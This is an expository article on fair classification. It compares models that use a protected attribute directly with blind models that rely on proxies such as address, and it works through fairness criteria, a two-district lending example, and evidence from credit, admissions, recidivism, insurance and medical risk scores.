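# Fairness for classifiers that use a protected attribute directly and for classifiers that use proxies for it

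## How the two settings differ

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, release before trial or extra medical care. Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that studies whether such decisions disadvantage people because of race, sex or another protected attribute, meaning a characteristic whose use in decisions is restricted by law or ethics. Some models receive the protected attribute as an input, alongside income or job history. Others do not receive it but use a proxy for it, such as a home address. If two groups live in different places, a model that relies on addresses will still give them different results.

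Leaving out the protected attribute usually does not make a classifier fair, though designers have often hoped it would. Some models that are not given the attribute reconstruct it from other inputs, while others rely on a relevant fact that is unevenly distributed between groups.

### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a rule that turns information about a person into a decision. X denotes the inputs (income, address, credit history), A the protected attribute, Y the outcome the decision maker wants to predict, and Ŷ the decision. For a lender, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves the loan. Work on crime and default often uses 1 for the bad outcome instead. This switch swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" and often causes confusion, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook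 on fairness in machine learning.

Most classifiers work in two steps. A model first computes a score R, an estimate of the chance that Y = 1. The best score the inputs allow is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of good outcomes among people with inputs x. It describes that group as a whole, not any individual in it. The decision maker then picks a threshold t and approves everyone whose score is above it.

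The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a lender gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. A loan with repayment probability r earns r − 4(1 − r) on average, which is positive when r exceeds 0.80. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) generalize this calculation by assigning a separate value to each combination of decision and outcome. They also defend a single threshold for everybody as a fairness standard in its own right, because it holds all applicants to the same level of risk.

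### The two settings and the three moments of access

An attribute-aware model computes Ŷ = f(X, A), so two people with identical X can get different decisions if they belong to different groups. An attribute-blind model computes Ŷ = f(X), so two people with identical X always get the same decision. Any gap in decision rates between the groups must then come from differences in their distributions of X.

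A team can have access to A at three moments: in training, when it fits the model to past records; at the decision, when a new applicant comes in; and in an audit, when somebody compares results across groups. Definitions of attribute-blindness do not always restrict access at the same moments. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, call a setting attribute-blind when A is available in training only. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes "fairness through unawareness", the usual name for blindness as a fairness standard, as keeping A out of training as well. A model that uses A in training but not at the decision can therefore be blind by the first definition but not by the second. Under the first definition, which is more convenient, a model is attribute-blind if it does not receive A at the decision, even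 if A is used in training or an audit.

| A in training | A at the decision | A in the audit | Resulting arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Attribute-aware model |
| Only to set thresholds | Yes | Yes | Blind score with a threshold for each group; the decision as a whole is attribute-aware |
| Yes | No | Yes | Attribute-blind model, trained to limit group differences |
| No | No | Yes | Attribute-blind model that an auditor can still check |
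| No | No | No | Attribute-blind model whose group differences nobody can measure directly |

There is a separate literature on methods that use A in training but not at the decision. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) calls these methods disparate learning processes. The training algorithm takes in X, Y and A and returns a function of X alone. Some methods add a penalty or a constraint on group differences to the training objective, and others alter the training data beforehand. Their appeal is that the finished model can be used without asking applicants for their race.

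Leaving A out of the whole process is a much bigger step than leaving it out of only the decision, because most fairness methods need A at some point, either to define the criterion or to carry out the correction (*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, 2026). A lender that never records race, for example, cannot compute its own approval rate for each race. A can also be used without applicants revealing it to the decision maker. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, develops cryptographic protocols that let a decision maker train a model on encrypted values of A and let an outside body check the model.

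### Four criteria

*Treatment parity* requires that people with the same X get the same decision regardless of group: f(x, a) = f(x, b) for every x. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this anti-classification. Lipton and colleagues chose "treatment parity" to distinguish the technical condition from the legal concept of disparate treatment, because a model can satisfy the condition and still break the law. Every attribute-blind model satisfies treatment parity by construction. An auditor can test an attribute-aware model by changing only A on an application and checking whether the decision changes.

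*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced *equal opportunity*, which requires equal approval rates in groups a and b among people whose true outcome is good: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). For a lender, these are the people who would repay.

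*Calibration within groups* applies to the score, not the decision. Among people with the same score, the rate of good outcomes must be the same in each group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b) for every r. A stricter version also requires that this rate equal r, so that 80% of people with a score of 0.80 repay. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that the two versions differ little, because a score that meets the looser one can be made to meet the stricter one by relabelling its values.

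Only treatment parity concerns the model's inputs. It is a property of the function f, so an auditor who has the model can check it without repayment data. The other three criteria depend on the group, the outcome and the score or decision, regardless of which inputs the model used. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious". A later paper also titled *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) similarly divides fairness definitions into those that limit the effect of protected characteristics on decisions and those that limit the disparities that decisions produce.

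The oblivious criteria differ in the data they require. Demographic parity requires only the groups and the decisions, which is an advantage where records of Y are unreliable, as Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017) note in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, but is also its main weakness. A company could satisfy demographic parity by hiring the same share of applicants from each group, even if it chose carefully from one group and at random from the other. The randomly chosen employees would then build a bad track record for their group. Hardt and colleagues add that if repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even the perfect classifier, which approves exactly those who will repay.

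A perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity. But equal opportunity and calibration both require knowing Y, and a lender does not find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Y also has to be worth predicting, because equal rates among people with good recorded outcomes achieve little if those outcomes reflect past unfairness.

When two groups repay at different rates, no score can be both independent of the group and calibrated within groups. Independence means that the score has the same distribution in both groups, and calibration within groups implies that people with the same score repay at the same rate in either group. If both held, the groups' overall repayment rates would have to be equal. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that, outside special cases such as perfect prediction,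 a score calibrated within groups also cannot have the same average in both groups for both repayers and defaulters.

### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

The classic case against blindness to a protected attribute is in an appendix to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). The appendix catalogues discriminatory practices and lists discrimination through "redundant encoding" right after open discrimination. In redundant encoding, a decision maker replaces the explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. Redlining, the refusal of financial services to particular neighbourhoods, is the best-known example. Dwork and colleagues were thinking mainly of online advertising, where decisions draw on months or years of browsing history. They argue that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile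 almost surely does not hide that a man is gay. They cite an informal study by Jernigan and Mistree, which found that a man's sexual preference could be predicted from those of his male friends alone. A decision can therefore depend on group membership without anyone intending it or knowing that the encoding exists.

Hardt and colleagues also object that unawareness is ineffective because other features predict the protected attribute. They credit the point to Pedreshi, Ruggieri and Turini's 2008 work on discrimination-aware data mining.

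Classifiers can often infer a protected attribute from other features because, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain, most features correlate slightly with group membership and slight correlations add up. In their example, visiting pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female. Suppose each feature follows a bell curve whose average differs between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. An observer could then guess the group correctly 54% of the time from one feature, 84% from a hundred independent features, and nearly 98% from four hundred.

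If some function g recovers the protected attribute exactly from the other features, so that A = g(X), then for any attribute-aware rule f(X, A), the blind rule f(X, g(X)) makes the same decision about every person. Lipton and colleagues use this substitution to argue that the blind rule should be no less legally suspect than the aware one, even though it has treatment parity and the aware one may not. Exact recovery is unlikely, as they concede, but partial recovery is common.

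Hardt and colleagues also tested a race-blind rule on a sample of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003. They compared a lender that sets the most profitable threshold for each racial group with one that must use a single threshold for everybody. The race-blind lender kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but its threshold produced a large violation of equal opportunity: among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. This shows that race-blindness is a weak guarantee of fairness, though it does not prove that the scores encode race, since the gap could have other sources.

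Redundant encodings of A are common in large collections of features, but a short, carefully chosen list may not contain a good one, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan acknowledge. Gajane and Pechenizkiy cite some studies in which a blind approach worked for particular tasks. More importantly, even if a model could recover A from its inputs, its decisions may not depend on doing so. When a model is trained only for accuracy, recovering A helps only if A improves the prediction of Y once the other inputs are known.

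Dwork and colleagues' alternative requires that similar people get similar treatment. They assume a public measure d(x, y) of how different two people are for the task at hand, and require the two people's chances of each decision to differ by no more than that distance. A lender could not then use addresses to treat two people differently if they were equally creditworthy under the measure. This protection depends on the measure, and Dwork and colleagues describe justifying the assumption that one is available as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Comparing people from different groups may take human judgement.

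### A lender with two districts

An invented example shows what the criteria can and cannot reveal about a blind model. A lender has 1,000 applicants, who belong to two groups and live in two districts.

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Group b | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The lender knows only each applicant's district. District predicts group fairly well, since guessing "a" for everyone in North and "b" for everyone in South would be right for 800 people out of 1,000. The lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so its threshold is a repayment probability of 0.80.

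In Case 1, 90% of applicants in group a and 70% in group b would repay, regardless of district. In Case 2, 90% of applicants in North and 70% in South would repay, regardless of group. In both cases, 800 of the 1,000 applicants would repay.

The blind lender scores each district by its overall repayment rate. In Case 1, North contains 400 people who repay at 90% and 100 who repay at 70%, so it has 360 + 70 = 430 repayers out of 500, a score of 0.86. South has 90 + 280 = 370 repayers out of 500, a score of 0.74. In Case 2 the scores are 0.90 and 0.70. In both cases North is above the threshold and South is below it, so the lender approves everybody in North and nobody in South.

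| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in North | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Score in South | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Approval rate, group a | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate, group b | 20% | 20% |
| Approval rate among repayers, group a | 80% | 84% |
| Approval rate among repayers, group b | 20% | 24% |
| Actual repayment in North, group a / group b | 90% / 70% | 90% / 90% |
| Actual repayment in South, group a / group b | 90% / 70% | 70% / 70% |

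The same people get the same loans in both cases. In Case 1 the district predicts repayment only because it indicates the group, while in Case 2 the group makes no difference once the district is known. The definition of "proxy" is disputed, so the district might count as one in one case, both or neither, but few people would say the two lenders are doing exactly the same thing.

An auditor cannot distinguish the two cases by their approval rates. Demographic parity fails by 60 percentage points in both, and treatment parity holds in both because the lender does not have A. Equal opportunity fails by 60 points in Case 1 and by a little over 59 in Case 2, a difference that would be hard to notice in a real sample.

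Calibration within groups does distinguish the two cases. In Case 2 it holds exactly, because applicants with a score of 0.90 repay at 90% and those with a score of 0.70 repay at 70%, in both groups. In Case 1 it fails in both districts. Applicants in North all have a score of 0.86, but those from group a repay at 90% and those from group b at 70%. The lender therefore turns down 100 people from group a in South who are as likely to repay as anyone in the population, and lends to 100 people from group b in North whose repayment rate is below the lender's threshold.

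The best score r(x) is calibrated for any set of people that the inputs can pick out, so if the inputs reveal the group, the score is calibrated within groups even if nobody aimed for that. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, and the scores were very close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Calibration generally fails when the group matters to the outcome but the inputs do not reveal it. Case 1 is an example, since a fifth of each district belongs to the "wrong" group.

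Calibration does not prove good conduct, though. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could deliberately produce the pattern of Case 2 by basing its scores on neighbourhood alone and ignoring income and credit history. The scores would be calibrated as long as both groups defaulted at similar rates within each neighbourhood, but creditworthy people in the riskier neighbourhoods would still go without loans.

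The calibration test also works in the lender example only because district is an imperfect guide to group. If the lender in Case 1 had richer inputs that identified everyone's group, it would score group a at 0.90 and group b at 0.70. Calibration would then hold, and the only sign that distinguished Case 1 from Case 2 would disappear. The test becomes less informative as a blind model's inputs encode the attribute more completely.

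Hardt and colleagues use two imagined scenarios to prove a stronger result of this type. In the first, a model has a feature equivalent to A, such as the languages spoken at an applicant's home, and an individual record that is related to A only through Y. The most accurate score adds the two, so a person's group raises or lowers their score. In the second, the model has a measure of wealth, which differs between groups and predicts repayment directly. The group adds nothing once wealth is known, so the most accurate score is wealth itself. Most people would call the first score profiling but hesitate to say that of the second. Hardt and colleagues choose the probabilities so that the joint distribution of Y, A and the most accurate score is identical in the two scenarios, which means no oblivious test can distinguish them. Both scores are calibrated within groups, and both violate equalized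 odds (equal opportunity plus equal approval rates among people who would default).

Giving the auditor the features themselves doesn't help much either. In the paper's construction, the wealth variable can equal the sum of the group marker and the individual record, so the same dataset fits both explanations. To choose between them, the auditor has to know what the features mean or assume what causes what.

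## Deciding whether the model should receive the protected attribute

A designer who has A on file still has to decide whether the model should receive it when a new applicant comes in. The auditor's test for treatment parity can help with this decision by showing how much the model would rely on A.

### Changing the attribute and nothing else

The test switches A in a record and keeps every value in X. Any features the designer built from A, such as a term multiplying sex by years of work, must be recomputed. For a score, the difference r(x, a) − r(x, b) is the direct effect of the attribute on that person's score. An auditor should repeat the switch over many records and examine the full distribution of differences, because increases for some people can cancel out decreases for others in an average.

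Suppose the lender with two districts starts recording each applicant's group. In Case 1, the best score is then 0.90 for group a and 0.70 for group b, so changing an applicant's recorded group from b to a adds 0.20 and turns a refusal into an approval. In Case 2, only the district matters, so the same change does not affect the score, even though the model receives the group.

A blind model, one that does not receive the protected attribute, always passes a test for direct use of that attribute, however far apart its approval rates for different groups are. Regression audits have the same flaw, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. An auditor who adjusts for every risk variable that a blind lender used will correctly find that race has no further effect on the decision, but will not know whether the lender misjudges some group's risk. INSEAD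 Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* describes a similar case involving the Apple Card in 2019. A man received a credit line 20 times his wife's although her credit record was better, and New York's financial regulator found no fair-lending violation because the company had not used gender data.

The check also holds X fixed, although A may have shaped it. When the check switches a Case 2 applicant in South from b to a, it leaves them in South. But if group b lives mostly in South because landlords in North turned its members away for generations, the same person would probably live in North if they had been born into group a. If group membership fully explains where people live, the average Case 2 score is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86 for group a and 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.74 for group b. Group membership then changes the average score by 0.12, but the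 check gives zero.

Counterfactual fairness, a criterion from Kusner and colleagues, requires that a person would have received the same decision if their protected attribute A had been different, with everything that depends on A changing too. Applying it requires a causal model of how group membership shapes addresses, schooling and income, and people will disagree about that model. Gajane and Pechenizkiy, who include the criterion in their survey, add that counterfactual reasoning is susceptible to hindsight bias.

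There is some doubt about what the simple switch even means for race. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that domain knowledge usually points to little or no direct effect of a protected attribute on the outcome, so that race must predict through the many social conditions that correlate with it. If so, changing a person's race and nothing else is an operation that exists mainly in spreadsheets. It remains a good test of what a model does with its inputs, and a poor one of what group membership does to people. (Swapping the group in a prompt to a language model is a variant with complications of its own.)

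### The case for leaving it out

Excluding attributes from the model has a good deal of popular support. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), lay participants wrote their own fairness rules for an AI system. Twelve of them produced 18 criteria about how the system should reach its decisions, and 10 of those criteria, from nine people, listed features to keep out of training. One participant excluded gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone, a list that goes well beyond protected attributes.

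Defenders of withholding the attribute can appeal first to the equal treatment of individuals. They can argue that two people with the same file should get the same answer, and that nobody should lose a loan over a trait they did not choose and cannot change. In Case 1, 70 of the 100 applicants from group b who live in North would repay. A lender that receives the group turns all of them down because other members of their group default more often. The score's accuracy on average does not address their complaint.

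One reply is that every score judges people by the record of others who resemble them on paper. The blind lender judges everyone in South this way, and few people choose the district they grow up in either. This seems right, but the two cases are still not equal, because race and sex have historically been grounds for exclusion, while districts have mostly become so because of who lived in them.

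Stigma is a separate worry that comes up most in medicine. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*, acknowledge that race-aware models may reinforce a belief in biological determinism or add to the stigma that marginalized people already face. Some patients also take offence at the use of race. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) argues that it would be a serious mistake to let offence stop the effort to make risk assessments as accurate as possible. It treats race as one more covariate and holds that a doctor can use it to predict disease without a causal explanation of why it helps. This position is coherent if the only question is how to treat an individual patient, but it does less to address concerns about what medical students learn from seeing race used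 routinely in risk calculators.

The categories are also crude. Licoppe, An and colleagues' *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) used records from a Boston hospital in which race and ethnicity took 33 forms. The researchers reduced these to five groups by keeping the first word of each entry. A coarse group may mean different things in different datasets. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) compared the lung function of healthy adults across racial groups after adjusting for age and sex. For people of "other or unknown" race, the difference was −445 mL in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and −695 mL in an American national survey. A correction learned from the first dataset would be off by 250 mL in the second.

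A final concern is abuse. A lender that uses race to correct a score could later use it to keep customers out, and applicants would have no way to tell. A flat ban on using race is easy to state and fairly easy to check. American equality law has moved far toward such a ban. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article critical of the result, describes the law as treating race-conscious action meant to repair harm much like race-conscious action driven by animus, and attributes the custom of leaving race out of most machine learning models to this commitment. Evidence about accuracy does not really address the risk of abuse, because that risk comes from the people who will run the model later.

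None of these arguments is a reason to stop collecting A, because bias is harder to detect without it, as *Race-Aware Algorithms* warns. Amazon removed gender and names from the data for a hiring model, but the model still discriminated against women. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the company noticed before using the model on real applicants because it still had the gender data to test with.

### The case for including it

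A blind score is an average over groups. For two groups,

r(x) = P(A = a | X = x) · r(x, a) + P(A = b | X = x) · r(x, b).

This is where North's score of 0.86 in Case 1 came from. Subtracting the blind score from the aware one gives the amount by which inclusion moves a member of group a:

r(x, a) − r(x) = P(A = b | X = x) · [r(x, a) − r(x, b)].

The bracket is the result of the attribute-change check, so its sign shows which group gains. Including the attribute raises a group's scores if its members do better than other people with the same X, and lowers them if they do worse. The size of the change also depends on the first factor. Scores change more for a group that is rare among people with a given X, because the blind score at that X mostly describes everybody else. In North, inclusion adds 0.04 to the scores of group a and subtracts 0.16 from those of group b.

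The main technical argument for including the protected attribute is that the same input can predict different outcomes in different groups, and a model without the attribute has to treat that input the same way for everyone. INSEAD Knowledge gives an example in which women are better borrowers than men with equal work experience, so a woman with three years of experience is as good a risk as a man with five. Both deserve a loan, but a man with three years does not. Because only about 20% of past borrowers are women, a model without gender will base its estimate for three years of experience mostly on men, and will refuse everyone who has it, including the women.

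Family histories in medical records can also be less reliable for some patients than for others. If a patient's form lists no family history of cancer, the relatives may have been healthy or may never have been diagnosed, and missed diagnoses are more likely in families with poor access to doctors. *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reports on research into these gaps. Using race lets the model give less weight to family history where it is less reliable, without implying anything about biology. Zink, one of the researchers, doubts that family history is an isolated case.

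Including the protected attribute makes scores more accurate for each group, but it can still leave a group worse off. In Case 1, the aware lender approves everyone in group a and nobody in group b. The number of loans stays at 500, and profit rises from 150 units to 250. Group b's approval rate drops from 20% to zero, and its 70 reliable borrowers in North lose their loans. Anyone who recommends including the attribute as a fairness measure has to explain why the real case is more like that of the women with three years' experience than that of group b.

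### Admissions

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known argument that withholding the protected attribute from a model backfires. It argues that designers should estimate the prediction using all available data, including race, regardless of their preference for equity. That preference can affect how the predictions are used, for example through a different threshold for each group.

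Their example is college admissions. According to an opinion article in Inside Higher Ed, they used data on grades, test scores and race from a nationally representative American study that began in 1988 to build algorithms that admitted the students most likely to earn high college grades. The race-aware algorithm admitted a more diverse class than the race-blind one, and fewer students who went on to do badly. This was because, as in the work-experience example, the same test score corresponded to different college grades for black and white students.

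This result is attractive because it requires no trade-off between equity and efficiency, but it comes from a simulation that measured only college grades, and colleges care about other outcomes too. Such rankings are also noisy. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) retrained the same ranking model on resampled versions of the same data, and at most 9% of applicants landed in the top 20% every time. Removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants, which is a reason to include it, though applicants might reasonably worry more about how few of them were consistently ranked in the top 20%.

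### Credit

Women are the group that gains in Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues' *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022). The researchers used a large public dataset from Home Credit, a global consumer lender, to simulate how a firm would build its model under three kinds of law. Singapore lets firms collect gender and use it in the model. Canada and the EU let them collect it but not use it for individual lending decisions. The United States prohibits both.

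Removing gender multiplied measured discrimination by nearly 2.8 and cut profit by about 0.25%. Machine learning models discriminated less than traditional ones such as logistic regression. In the machine learning models, the harm arose because removing gender changed how the training procedure constructed and selected the other features.

The figure of 2.8 is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. The measure compares the share of approved applicants in each group who turn out to be good borrowers, and that share can differ even when every score is perfect. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues explain this problem, which economists call inframarginality. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. If most approved women have a risk of 2% and most approved men a risk of 8%, the approved women will default less often, although the lender held everybody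 to the same standard.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues had access to the actual risk variables of an American online lender and examined 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019. The lender had received neither race nor gender for these loans, so for the audit the platform estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. The researchers reasoned that if a lender prices risk correctly, loans to each group should earn about the same return. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, and loans to black borrowers earned 7.7%. Women's loans earned 9.1% and men's 8.3%. Black borrowers and men were therefore getting relatively cheap credit for the risk they posed.

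The lender withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a blind model on the same variables. It underestimated default among black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. The lender's interest rates suggested the same errors, since at any given rate black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. When the researchers added race and gender to the model, the errors disappeared. Approval rates rose by 1.5 percentage points for women and fell by 3 points for black applicants, whose average interest rate went up by 0.8 points.

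Women are therefore like the women with three years' experience, and black borrowers are like group b. The same change to the model helps one protected group and hurts another. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues suggest, as one of many possible explanations for the extra defaults, that black borrowers may have less access to informal financial help from family and friends when money runs short. Credit files don't record this help. If the explanation is right, an accurate score would penalize people for having poorer relatives. American law currently forbids the aware model in any case.

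Using a more powerful model does not settle whether it should receive the protected attribute. *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine learning predictions of default on American mortgages and found that black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the newer technology. A flexible model could produce this result by finding real relationships between inputs and default that a simple model misses, or by reconstructing the excluded attribute from other inputs. The paper attributes the wider disparities in interest rates mainly to the first mechanism, though reconstruction of race remains a real risk.

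### Courts and insurance

The case for including a protected attribute is probably clearest for sex in recidivism scores. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates their risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that in Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who detains everyone above a fixed score will therefore detain some women who are no more dangerous than men the judge releases. Some places, including Wisconsin, now use separate tools for women.

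Motor insurance presents the same choice, and there the EU decided against using the protected attribute. Since December 2012, after the Test-Achats ruling, insurers in the EU have had to offer men and women the same premium for the same cover. Young women have fewer expensive accidents than young men, so a common premium should leave them paying more, relative to young men, than their risk warrants. Insurers can still account for part of this difference in risk by using inputs that correlate with sex, such as occupation or type of car. Whether using these proxies is better than asking for a customer's sex depends on how much weight one gives to equal treatment in itself.

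### Medicine

In medicine, a high risk score often brings something the patient wants, such as a scan or a drug. Giving the model the protected attribute then helps groups at higher risk instead of hurting them.

In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model performance*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) used data on 931,186 women to test the effect of removing race from a model that helps doctors decide how often to screen women and whether to add imaging. Among women screened every year, the model without race predicted only 61% as many advanced cancers as black women developed, and 128% as many as Asian women developed. With race included, predictions matched outcomes in every group, as one would expect from a model with a term for each group.

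Of the black women who developed advanced cancer, the model with race placed 75.3% at intermediate or high risk, and the model without race placed 47.5%. But the model with race also put 58.5% of all black women in those categories, compared with 24.1% for the model without it. Most of these women will never develop advanced cancer, and extra screening will lead to false alarms and benign biopsies for some. Most women would probably accept those harms, given how serious a missed cancer can be.

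Other results are much less dramatic. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues studied heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They ran the standard race-aware model several times for each patient, changing only race, and averaged the results, weighting each race by how common it was among people with the same other risk factors. This uses the attribute-change check to produce a blind score by the formula above. The blind scores were badly calibrated. For example, they underestimated the risk of heart disease and lung cancer in black patients and overestimated the risk of lung cancer in Asian and Hispanic patients.

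Yet between 95% and 98% of people got the same recommendation either way, because a different score changes the recommendation only if it crosses the threshold. Those whose recommendation did change lost little, because they were close to the threshold, which, as with the lender, is best set where acting gains nothing on average. If correct treatment is worth 1 unit, a patient whose true risk is 8% loses 0.005 units when a blind score puts them below the usual 7.5% threshold for statins. Across the population, using the blind model for heart disease instead of treating nobody added 388 units of benefit per 10,000 people, and race-aware scores added about 2 more.

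That reassurance depends on setting the threshold at the risk where treatment has zero net benefit. If there are only enough statins for people above 12%, a patient at 12.5% whom a blind score puts below that threshold loses 0.05 units, ten times as much. In the researchers' version of this scenario, race-aware scores gained black patients about 80 units per 10,000, on top of 533 from the blind model. The breast cancer cut-offs come from percentiles of risk in the screened population, so women near them may also have a lot at stake. All of this assumes that the race-aware models are right, as Coots, Saghafian and colleagues acknowledge.

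Better inputs have so far not made up for leaving race out of diabetes predictions. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) found that predictions from age and body mass index alone were substantially miscalibrated by race, and remained so with family history and other factors added. Including race improved aggregate outcomes for every racial group, though the people who had received the wrong recommendation without it lost relatively little.

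Kidney disease is a case for withholding the protected attribute. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The developers of the standard equation noticed that it consistently underestimated function in black patients, so they added a race term that raised the estimates. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) reports that, as a result, fewer black patients were diagnosed with chronic kidney disease, referred to a specialist or evaluated for a transplant. Black Americans already had higher rates of kidney failure. Defenders of the term warned that dropping it would lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment. That is a fair point about accuracy, but too much monitoring is less harmful than joining a transplant list late. A race-free equation has now largely replaced the old one.

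### When inclusion helps and when it harms

Whether a model should receive the protected attribute depends on the model, which is why these results seem to conflict. Most of them follow from whether a group's risk is higher or lower than that of other people with the same X, and from whether a high-risk score brings help or a burden.

| The group's risk at the same X | A high-risk score brings help | A high-risk score brings a burden |
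|---|---|---|
| Higher than other people's | Inclusion brings more help (black women, advanced breast cancer) | Inclusion brings more refusals (black borrowers, online loans) |
| Lower than other people's | Inclusion brings less help (black patients, kidney disease) | Inclusion lifts part of the burden (women, credit and recidivism) |

A designer can find the right row by fitting one model with A and one without, and comparing their calibration in each group. Comparing their overall accuracy is not enough, because it may hardly change even when the attribute matters. A common measure of it is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Adding race and gender raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.667 for the online lender, and adding race raised it from 0.677 to 0.682 for advanced breast cancer.

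The table assumes that Y records what the decision maker cares about, but Y often records a past decision instead. Licoppe and colleagues trained neural networks on 376,211 emergency visits to predict whether staff would admit the patient. Adding race raised the AUC only from 0.838 to 0.839, but it lowered the predicted chance of admission by an average of 3.1% for black patients and 5.0% for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9% for white patients. These shifts almost disappeared when the researchers balanced the groups and shuffled the race labels, so they came from the race input.

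The aware model is better if black and Hispanic patients needed admission less often than white patients with the same symptoms. But if staff were more reluctant to admit them, the model has only learned to reproduce the staff's decisions more accurately. Admission records can't show which is true. The case for including the protected attribute is weak with an outcome like this, because including it only improves the fit to Y. Excluding it doesn't solve the problem either, since the blind model learned from the same decisions.

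The last step is to establish whether a more specific measurement could replace A. Sometimes the attribute contributed very little. A 2007 calculator that estimated the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean gave black and Hispanic women a 15–18% lower likelihood of success than white women. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that tests in the United States, Canada and Sweden found no meaningful benefit from the race categories, and that a 2021 version that replaces them with clinical factors such as chronic hypertension performs equally well. Race-neutral lung equations likewise predicted respiratory disease and death about as well as race-specific ones.

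The American Heart Association also left race out of its PREVENT equations for cardiovascular risk. According to the review, they perform comparably to the older model, which used race. Doctors can add an index of social deprivation, based on the patient's home address, that reflects the conditions that plausibly cause heart disease more directly than race does.

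## Deciding whether an input is a proxy

The deprivation index in the PREVENT equations and the best-known proxy for race both come from home addresses. One doctor might call the index a better measure of what makes people ill, and another might call it a proxy for race. They could disagree even if they agreed on all the data, because "proxy" has several meanings.

### What "zip code is a proxy for race" can mean

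Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares two sentences. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes an association in the population that lets anyone who knows where applicants live guess their race fairly well. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what a particular model does. Tschantz breaks such claims into elements, four of which matter most for a practitioner.

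*Proxy capacity* is how accurately someone could recover A from the input. In the lender example, district recovers the group for 80% of applicants.

*Proxy use* means that the input influences the model's output. If a lender keeps addresses on file but never gives them to its model, the addresses have proxy capacity but no proxy use. The difference matters for images. A learning algorithm could probably predict skin colour from any set of face photographs, but that doesn't mean every face recognition model uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*).

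*Effect on outcomes*, which Tschantz calls bottom-line impact, means that decisions are associated with the group. A model can use a proxy without this effect if its other inputs offset the proxy's influence.

*Capacity-induced use* means that the model uses the input because the input reveals the group. In the lender example, this element is present only in Case 1, while the other three are present in both cases.

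Tschantz treats being a proxy as a matter of degree, with no firm cut-off. The word "proxy" fits better when more elements are present and when they are stronger.

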